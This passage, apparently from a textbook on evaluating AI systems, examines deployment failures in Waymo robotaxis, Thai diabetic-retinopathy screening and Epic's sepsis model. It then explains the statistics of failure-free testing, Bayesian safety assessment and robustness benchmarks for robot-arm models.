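Waymo replied to the November 2026 query that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and supports more discussion of how recalls should work for software that keeps changing. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras, although the summer holidays make up much of the period. It is weaker evidence for places where buses have no cameras.

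NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair is compatible with a large improvement. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, and NHTSA opened its query about fifty weeks after that date. If there were 100 incidents, 40 before the repair and 60 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2, or by nearly three quarters (somewhat less if we leave out the school holidays). The Austin figures also suggest an improvement. The district recorded 19 violations in the first thirteen weeks or so of the school year and five more in the next eight weeks, at least two of which were holidays. The rate roughly halved, which supports Waymo's claim of "material improvement" but not the idea that the problem was solved in November.

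Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of driverless vehicles for about thirty years, thinks the cars are much worse than people at stopping for school buses. His *The Waymo School Bus Problem* compares 24 violations with the roughly 200 cars Waymo had in Austin, a rate of 12%, and estimates that about 1% of the area's human drivers have received a citation for the same offense. He also quotes an Austin police chief's finding that 98% of the drivers who received one did not get a second. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect. A taxi that works all day meets far more school buses than a private car does, and if it meets twelve times as many, the rates per encounter are equal. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Outsiders need that number to check either Koopman's comparison or Waymo's claim to be better than people.

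Koopman's other argument does not depend on the number. He says a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and that when it can't be, the company should remove that situation from the conditions in which it has declared the car fit to operate. The district had asked for something similar. It wanted Waymo off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee compliance, and Waymo declined. Koopman also suggests less drastic measures, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The latter would have caused Waymo little more than some delays, and it is hard to see why the company could not have done it while it found out whether the repair worked.

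### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after testing them with its employees. By then its cars had driven a very long way on city streets without anyone at the wheel. Freeways are simpler in some ways, with no crossings and few pedestrians, but they also have construction closures, which appear overnight, vary from site to site and put workers on foot next to fast traffic.

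According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first known incidents happened in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The road authorities had planned all of these closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced measures that included better awareness of closures, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have given more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

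Waymo took its cars off the freeways again and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to the freeways on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo made operational changes too, including more help from remote workers.

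This lasted less than five months. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Several cars had entered another construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two more safety recalls on a single day, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

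This is largely a case of covariate shift, because the inputs differed from one episode to the next. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on a ramp. Advance notice of planned closures is a sensible remedy for that, but it does little for a car that steers between two cones from the next lane. In November there were also police cars in the road. Waymo designed each repair around the previous failure. The June software went further than the April measures, since it changed how the system weighs hazards in general. But a construction zone can differ from earlier ones in many ways, and Waymo had roughly twenty weeks of freeway driving with the repair before the next failure became public.

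It is unclear whether the November cars failed for the reasons Waymo gave in June or for new ones. If the cause is the same, the repair was inadequate, and Waymo can presumably improve it. If the causes are new, there may be more of them, and Waymo could repair one without fixing the others. An earlier recall gives some support to the possibility of new causes. In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described Waymo cars on faster roads that slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop. Again, the system at least partly detected an unusual obstruction but handled it badly.

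### How a car can be safer on average and still fail

Waymo has strong evidence in its favor. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune also reported, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That rate is based on crashes counted in real use, and none of the evidence about school buses or freeway closures contradicts it.

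The main reason is that the two kinds of evidence measure different things. A car that passes a loading school bus without hitting anyone breaks the law and puts children at risk, but doesn't add to the number of injury crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so its cars could have passed twice as many buses without changing the 82% figure. An injury statistic reflects this danger only after somebody is hurt. It does include events such as the one in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when, according to NHTSA, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, causing minor injuries.

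Even if the violations had led to crashes, the average might hardly have moved. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, only one of them at a stopped school bus. Driverless cars that have 82% fewer crashes everywhere else, but ten times as many at school buses, would have about 180 crashes elsewhere and 10 at the buses. The total of 190 is still 81% fewer than the human drivers had. This is the weighted average of success rates from the previous section, with a very small weight on school buses.

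The miles also come from many versions of the software, and Koopman objects that most of them were driven by versions other than the one now on the road. The August 2025 update supports his objection, since it broke something that had worked before. But the objection is weaker than he suggests, because a company that has replaced its software many times and kept its injury rate low has some evidence that its updates don't usually make the cars more dangerous overall. The record still can't show that the latest version is safe in any particular situation.

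When The Independent asked about school buses, a Waymo spokesperson nevertheless answered with the company's average, saying that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure should matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to allow driverless taxis in a city, but it is almost irrelevant to a school district that wants to know whether the cars will stop for its buses.

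### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and early treatment prevents most of the resulting blindness. Thailand has far too few eye specialists to examine everyone with diabetes, so nurses in local clinics photograph patients' retinas and send the photographs away for grading. Patients used to wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google had a model that could grade a photograph in a few minutes.

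*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the model on 25,326 retinal photographs from the national screening programme in Thailand, the country where it was to be used. The model detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, against 74% for the human graders who normally did the work. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly passed, was 96%, against 98% for the graders. Few medical models of the time had a test so close to their intended use. But the test included only gradable photographs, meaning those clear enough to judge.

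Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then watched the system in use at eleven clinics and interviewed the nurses, for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Google had designed the system to reject any photograph too poor to grade reliably. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. A good retinal photograph needs a wide pupil and therefore a dark room, and only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly. Nurses with a long queue of patients had little time to retake photographs, and they were annoyed when the system rejected ones they considered readable.

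Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital. This could mean a long journey and a day without pay for a visit that might turn out to be unnecessary, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The system also had to upload each photograph for grading, which was slow in several clinics. At one of them, the internet connection failed for two hours, and the staff screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

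The patients, the disease and the country were much the same as in the earlier test, but the quality of the photographs and the surrounding conditions had changed. If the model catches 97% of cases among the photographs it accepts, and it accepts 79% of photographs, it catches about 76% of all cases by itself and leaves the rest to people. The true share was probably lower, because some conditions that cloud the eye, and so spoil the photograph, are common in the elderly diabetic patients who are at risk.

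Beede and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show that it was inaccurate. Refusing to grade a bad photograph is also much safer than guessing. One can reasonably argue that the system worked correctly and that the problem was the clinics' rule, since they did not have to make every patient with a rejected photograph travel elsewhere. The researchers changed that rule during the study so that a specialist looked at the rejected photographs first.

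Later results support this more favourable reading. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the model had a sensitivity of 91%, against 85% for the retina specialists who read the same photographs, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The model did a few points worse in the clinics than on archived photographs, but still did better than the specialists. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the model after several years of routine use at 45 sites in Tamil Nadu. For severe disease, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 96%. The difficulties in the Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019 therefore belong to the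 past, and the episode is fairly encouraging because the developers sent people to observe the clinics and then changed the procedure to suit what they found.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and every hour of delay in treatment makes death more likely. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, offered its customers a model that calculates a sepsis risk score every fifteen minutes from vital signs, test results and other entries in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

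Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and told customers that its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia, and guessing gives 0.5. The model was proprietary, and few people outside the company had examined it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores that Epic's sepsis model had calculated during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan with what had happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The AUC was 0.63. The results below are for an alarm set at a score of 6, which is within the range that Epic recommended.

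| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and would have raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. About one alarm in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Many of those patients were already receiving antibiotics because doctors had noticed the infection. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 alarms.

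Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from what counted as a successful prediction. Wong and colleagues used only the scores from before the onset of sepsis, when a warning would be useful to a doctor. When they added the scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, well inside Epic's range. By then, doctors have often ordered blood tests and antibiotics, and these orders appear in the record the model uses to calculate its score, so the model was partly detecting that doctors suspected sepsis. The pneumonia model that could identify the hospital an X-ray came from had a similar problem, since in both cases the cue predicted the label but didn't help with the intended purpose.

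Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this more directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same university's hospitals. When they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, it fell to about chance.

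Epic replied that the 2021 study's analysis was hypothetical and ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the alarm on. Hospitals do need to choose their own threshold, but changing it reduces missed cases only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. It doesn't change the AUC of 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

A better defence is that an alarm can be useful even if it ranks patients badly, as long as hospitals use it in the right place. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. For half of the patients whom the Epic model flagged, the system alerted the doctors and a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others. This was one department with a pharmacist ready to act, so the trial doesn't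 show that the alarm helps on an ordinary ward. It does show that AUC alone is not enough to judge whether an alarm is useful.

Epic has since rebuilt the model, so the Michigan figures describe an old version. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022) reports that the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. One new figure can't replace the old ones, because a model trained on each hospital's own patients will differ somewhat between hospitals. A good result at one hospital shows that the method can work, but the others still have to check their own copies. Comparing recorded scores with later outcomes, as Wong and colleagues did, takes little effort, and a hospital can do it in a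 silent trial before any doctor sees an alarm.

### Sorting the failures by cause

As far as anyone has shown, the earlier evidence was accurate in all four cases. Thai specialists would have agreed with the model on most clear photographs, and Waymo's injury rate was low. The failures came from parts of the situation the evidence did not cover, and most cases had more than one cause.

| Cause | Cases | What the earlier evidence did not cover |
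|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Freeway closures; Thai clinics | Ramp signs, cones and police cars in new arrangements; photographs from rooms that were too bright |
| Outcomes | Sepsis model | Sepsis that doctors had not yet recognised |
| Workflow | Thai clinics; sepsis model | Long journeys after a rejected photograph; alarms about patients already under treatment |
| Human helper | School bus of 12 January 2026 | A remote worker's wrong answer |
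| Repair not retested in use | School buses after November 2025; freeway closures after April and June 2026 | Whether the failures stopped on the road before full service continued or resumed |

Only the first two rows concern what the model receives or predicts, and more held-out data from the same sources would not have helped with either. Developers can do the most about the last row. In each case, Waymo already knew which situation to watch and its fleet regularly encountered it, so it could have kept the restrictions in place until supervised cars had passed enough school buses or closures to show a difference.

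## How many trials a claimed failure rate needs

Suppose Waymo had supervised its repaired cars around school buses and they had stopped correctly for the first 20. Cars that failed at one bus in ten would still have a 12% chance of doing that, so 20 correct stops would not rule out a failure rate that high. After 300 correct stops in a row, a failure rate of one in a hundred would be hard to believe. The same calculation works for any component that can be tested repeatedly.

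### The bound after a test without failures

Let p be the probability that the component fails in one trial. If p is the same every time and the trials are independent, meaning that one outcome doesn't affect the chance of another, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

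The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. Twenty trials without a failure give a bound of 13.9%, and 300 give about 1%. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound becomes about 4.6/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
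| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Doctors know 3/n as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to anyone who would call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Because 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate and not an estimate of it, a component that has passed 20 trials may never fail.

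"95% confidence" means that a component with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. People often take it to mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, and Ladkin (2015) explains it that way in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The two interpretations give almost the same bound if every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, which lowers the bound after 300 passes from 1% to about 0.64%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback object that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and they prefer using what people actually know.

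A test that allows no failures also rejects many good components. A component that fails once in 200 trials on average easily meets a 1% requirement, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n for n trials, so they need 473 trials to show 1%. They should choose between the two tests in advance. If they start with 299 trials and extend the test to 473 after a single failure, a component with a true failure rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

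### Rates that testing cannot reach

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, treated each mile as a trial and calculated that driverless cars would have to go about 275 million miles without a single death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

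| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

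Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles because it requires observing about 96 deaths, and deaths are rare. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so they need far fewer miles. Large improvements also need fewer miles than small ones, which makes Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes easier to support. Waymo's 270 million miles are only about enough for the easiest of the three calculations about deaths, and it drove most of them after it began carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock are still right that test driving alone is not enough to support a claim about deaths before release.

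Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

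One way engineers had hoped to avoid such long testing was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

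The other idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two fail together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't, it could be as high as one in a hundred per hour. Showing that the versions are independent enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. The same is probably true of two neural networks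 trained on similar images, so a developer can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

The argument does not rule out testing for more modest failure rates, and it depends on how often the system receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only 16 days to reach the aircraft requirement. This doesn't help with flight controls, which receive ten inputs a second or more, but it does help with components such as image classifiers, which can process very many stored pictures in a day. But somebody has to know the right answer for each picture, and the pictures have to resemble those the classifier will receive in use.

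### Demands that the test never included

The bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose that the apple sorter from earlier has sorted 300 apples without a mistake, so its failure rate is at most 1%. The orchard then begins to buy fruit from a neighbour, and 5% of the apples are now of a variety that the sorter has never handled. The trials don't exclude the possibility that it gets every one of those wrong. If u is the untested share and b the bound from the test, then

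bound in use = (1 − u) × b + u

In this case the bound is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%. Another 2,700 successes with the old varieties would reduce it to 5.1%, and no number of them could bring it below 5%.

A few trials with the new variety help much more. Thirteen successes give a bound of 20.6% on the failure rate for that variety, which contributes 5% × 20.6%, or about 1%, to the total. The bound in use falls from 5.95% to just under 2%. Confidence also falls, from 95% to about 90%, because two 95% bounds must now hold at once.

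Assuming that the sorter fails on every new apple is pessimistic, since it probably does almost as well on a variety that looks like the old ones. But the evidence for that is what people know about apples and neural networks, not the 300 trials. If the 300 apples had been a random sample of the fruit the sorter would handle, no correction would be necessary, because each rare variety would have had its proper chance of turning up. By the same 3/n calculation, a particular variety missing from such a sample makes up at most about 1% of the fruit.

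Ladkin describes a case in ordinary software where the untested share is a single input. Some critical programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of input values switches on. In that mode, the program produces output for the maintainer instead of doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records may cover thousands of failure-free hours in which this mode was never used. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's application, the program will occasionally fail, even though its inputs otherwise match those in the records.

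A test can also omit a condition because nobody thinks of it as an input. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Earlier trials had presumably all had a normal signal, so more trials like them would not have exposed the dependence.

### Dependent trials, missed failures and updates

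Even with the right mix of inputs, people often have fewer independent trials than they think. If 300 photographs come from 15 bursts of 20 nearly identical pictures, a component that gets one picture right will probably get the whole burst right. The test then contains about 15 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 18% rather than 1%.

Software with a memory raises a similar problem. Ladkin considers a customer who wants to rely on an operating system because it has run for 100 million hours without failing. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every moment. But an operating system that has just started is very unlikely to fail at once, while one whose memory has become corrupted may be certain to fail within microseconds. Counting each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial would be more defensible, although each run then has its own long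 sequence of inputs, and it is hard to show that future runs will be similar. A chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones, so the trial should likewise be the whole conversation. Three hundred good replies in ten conversations count as ten trials, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the rate of failed conversations.

Testers also have to notice every failure. If they catch only half, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate that is twice as high.

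The component must also stay the same, so trials run before a repair don't automatically count for the repaired version. Developers of driverless cars would like to use the trend over many versions instead. They often cite disengagements, which occur when a test car hands control to its human driver or the driver takes over. These are much more frequent than crashes and have become rarer over time.

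Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider such trends useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. Drivers may also become less attentive as the car improves, so disengagements can fall faster than dangerous situations do. A trend over many updates also doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, did not improve how its cars behaved around school buses.

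### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far ignore what people knew before the trials. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge as a prior distribution, which represents how plausible each failure rate was beforehand, and updates it with the test results. The prior matters a great deal when failures are rare. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no particular belief and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. If the requirement is a 50% chance of lasting a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer can conclude that the system meets the requirement only by more or less believing so before the test.

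Few people could justify a complete prior, which assigns a plausibility to every possible failure rate. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which may contain assumptions that nobody has evidence for. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this because it requires only one or two statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the car has met its design target". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method's result is the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

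Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the question that Kalra and Paddock had asked. Let ε be the design target, θ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a car is unacceptable but has the best chance of getting through the test. The resulting confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

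θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In their example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the target is a hundred times lower. An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%, so the odds must improve by a factor of about 2, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor with 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

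A death during the test greatly increases the number of miles needed. To support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. This assessor also starts with so little information that no number of miles will justify a claim that the car is better than its design target.

The reduction from 275 million to 69 million miles depends on the 90% being justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come partly from a simple safety system, written without machine learning and verifiable by ordinary methods, that stops the car when something goes wrong. A company's record with similar products could also contribute, but probably not much. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded n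 times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% this way would take eight earlier cars, each known to be a hundred times safer than a human driver, and no company has a record close to that. The statistical method usefully makes the assumption explicit, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to believe it.

#### Moving to a new city or a new version

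The same approach applies to distribution shift. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence has seen the car drive 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to move it to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe there, the old miles count in full, so no further miles are necessary. If the assessor is 99% confident, showing that the car is no worse than a human driver takes about 19 million more miles in the new city without a death. At 80% confidence, it takes about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software.

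The last figure is much higher than the 69 million miles for the first city because the assessor had strong evidence about the design target there, but has only an 80% belief in a comparison for the second. A very long record in the first city can even increase the number of miles needed in the second. This is because the least favourable prior includes a small chance that the car is almost perfect in the first city and unacceptable in the second, and an extremely good record in the first makes this more plausible. In practice, finding out how the two cities differ is therefore much more useful than continuing to drive in the first.

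#### Failure records with too little detail

Cautious methods can still give optimistic answers if the records omit information. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets a driverless car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by letting a dangerous plan through (a miss). Some operators record which type of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

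Recording the type of each failure doesn't affect the conclusion if there are no failures, but it can make a large difference after one. In one example, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while an assessor with the less detailed record needs about 10¹⁰. Under weaker prior assumptions, the assessor who knows the type can never regain confidence.

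This happens because the prior may allow for a good monitor that practically never misses a danger and fails only through rare false alarms. A recorded miss is then very strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. If the type of failure isn't recorded, it could have been a false alarm, so the monitor could still be good. The infinite result is an extreme case that disappears if the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each type of failure, but the thousandfold gap remains even then.

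Salako and Muhammad offer a way to handle records that omit the type of failure. If there are two failures of unknown type, the assessor calculates the confidence for two misses, for two false alarms and for one of each, and uses the lowest. It would usually be better to record the type when the failure occurs.

They also examine the case where the assessor isn't sure that the trials are independent. Confidence then rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls, approaching zero in a long enough run. A very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy, as they might for a car that drives the same quiet route every day.

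### Counting miles and testing scenarios

Because driving enough miles is expensive, developers increasingly test driverless cars on chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They can run these in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. The tests are a good way to produce situations that a car would rarely meet by chance, but it is less clear what passing many of them shows about the failure rate.

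Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, or pfs, for a scenario drawn at random from real use. If the possible scenarios fall into kinds, this is

pfs = Σ (share of kind i in use) × (failure rate in kind i)

This is the same kind of weighted average as the success rate in use. The weights are how often each kind of demand occurs, which is called the operational profile. A tester who doesn't know the weights can't turn the results into an overall rate.

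Many testers stop when they have covered a certain share of the possible combinations of speed, weather, road layout and so on. Zhao and colleagues object that this share depends on how finely testers divide each quantity, and that even full coverage doesn't show how much risk remains. They would base the decision to stop on the risk that assessors are willing to accept. The number of faults found isn't a guide either, because a team could fix dozens of faults that hardly matter without making the system safer in practice. Zhao and colleagues report that in a study of large IBM systems, more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

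Neither method is always better at finding the faults that matter. Suppose there are 100 kinds of scenario, and two teams can each run 1,000 tests on a car. One team runs ten tests of each kind, and the other draws all 1,000 at random from ordinary driving. The car has a single fault, which makes it fail in 10% of the cases of one kind.

| Where the fault is | Chance that ten tests of each kind find it | Chance that 1,000 random tests find it |
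|---|---|---|
| A kind that makes up 0.1% of driving | 65% | 10% |
| A kind that makes up 20% of driving | 65% | Almost 100% |

The scenario tests are much better at finding the rare fault, but the random tests are better at finding the common one, which causes 200 times as many failures. For a fault spread evenly over all the kinds, scenario testing has an advantage only if the testers are good at choosing cases that trigger it.

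The difference is larger when both teams finish without seeing a failure. The random tests then support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. In the scenario tests, ten successes on the most common kind of case can't rule out a 26% failure rate for that kind. As this kind makes up 20% of driving, the bound on the overall failure rate is about 5%, even if the testers chose the cases within each kind at random. They could lower this bound to about 0.3% by dividing the tests in proportion to real use, with 200 for the most common kind. But the rarest kind would then get only one test, with a 10% chance of finding the fault.

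## Building tests for changed conditions

The bounds in the previous section hold only for the mix of conditions that the testers ran, so somebody has to decide what to include. Robot manipulation offers good examples, because several groups have rerun the same benchmark, LIBERO, under changed conditions. In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm does jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. Most of the components that researchers test on it are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the arm's movements. Good ones succeed in 95 to 99% of attempts.

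Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the LIBERO benchmark tests a model on the tasks it was trained on, with the same objects, scenes and instructions, and only slight shifts in where the objects start. A model that has memorised the movements can therefore get nearly full marks.

### From operating conditions to a test plan

Building these tests starts with writing down the operating conditions, meaning the places, times, users and circumstances for which the developers declare the system fit. For a robot arm that puts used cups on a tray in a canteen, the conditions might include room light between 200 and 1,000 lux, a camera within two centimetres of its mark, no more than six other objects on the table, and typed orders from the staff. A tester can measure or count all of these. "Normal lighting" would be too vague to use, because after a failure the developer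 could always say that the lighting had not been normal.

The next step is to list what can vary. It helps to go through the places where a change can enter the system, which is how Chen, Li and colleagues chose 22 changes for their version of LIBERO in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026).

| Where the change enters | Examples from LIBERO-MOR | What it might be in the canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Blur, shadow, splashes, a partly hidden view, a moved camera | Steam on the lens |
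| Instruction | Rewording, ambiguity, irrelevant content, typing errors | A hurried order from new staff |
| The robot's sense of its own position | Errors in joint angles or gripper position, missing readings | A worn joint sensor |
| Commands to the motors | Errors, delays, lost commands | A busy wireless network |
| The scene itself | Extra objects, objects that move differently | A wet table |

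The list should include conditions at the operating limits and slightly past them. Tests outside the limits need their own pass criterion. At 150 lux, for example, the canteen robot doesn't have to succeed, but it should stop and not sweep cups onto the floor. A changed task must also remain possible. Zhou and colleagues require that the robot can still physically do the task and that the instruction still makes sense, and they limit how large each change can be.

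It is best to test each change alone at first, because this shows which one did the harm. Chen and colleagues tested each change at three strengths and compared every changed run with an unchanged one that had the same task and random seed. The model OpenVLA-OFT kept 60% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 29% under medium blur and 2% under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. If only mild blur had been tested, the two models would have seemed fairly similar.

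In use, changes also arrive together. On a winter evening the canteen may be both dim and crowded. Let s₀ be the normal success rate, s₁ and s₂ the rates under each change alone, and s₁₂ the rate under both. If each change reduced success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, then

s₁₂ / s₀ = (s₁ / s₀) × (s₂ / s₀)

A model can pass a test of each change separately and still do badly when two changes occur together. If their effects were independent, two changes that each leave 80% of normal success would together leave 64%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs drawn from six kinds of change, with 2,000 runs for each pair, and consistently found less success than independence would predict.

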